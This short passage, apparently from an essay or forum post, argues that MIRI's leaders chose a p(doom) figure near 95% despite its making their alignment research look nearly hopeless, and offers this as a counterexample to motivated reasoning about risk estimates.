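MIRI is a good counterexample to the idea that people choose numbers to justify the work they already do. A p(doom) near 50% would have made its alignment research look much more valuable than 95% did. Its leaders nevertheless settled on a figure that made that research look nearly hopeless, and then changed what they worked on.
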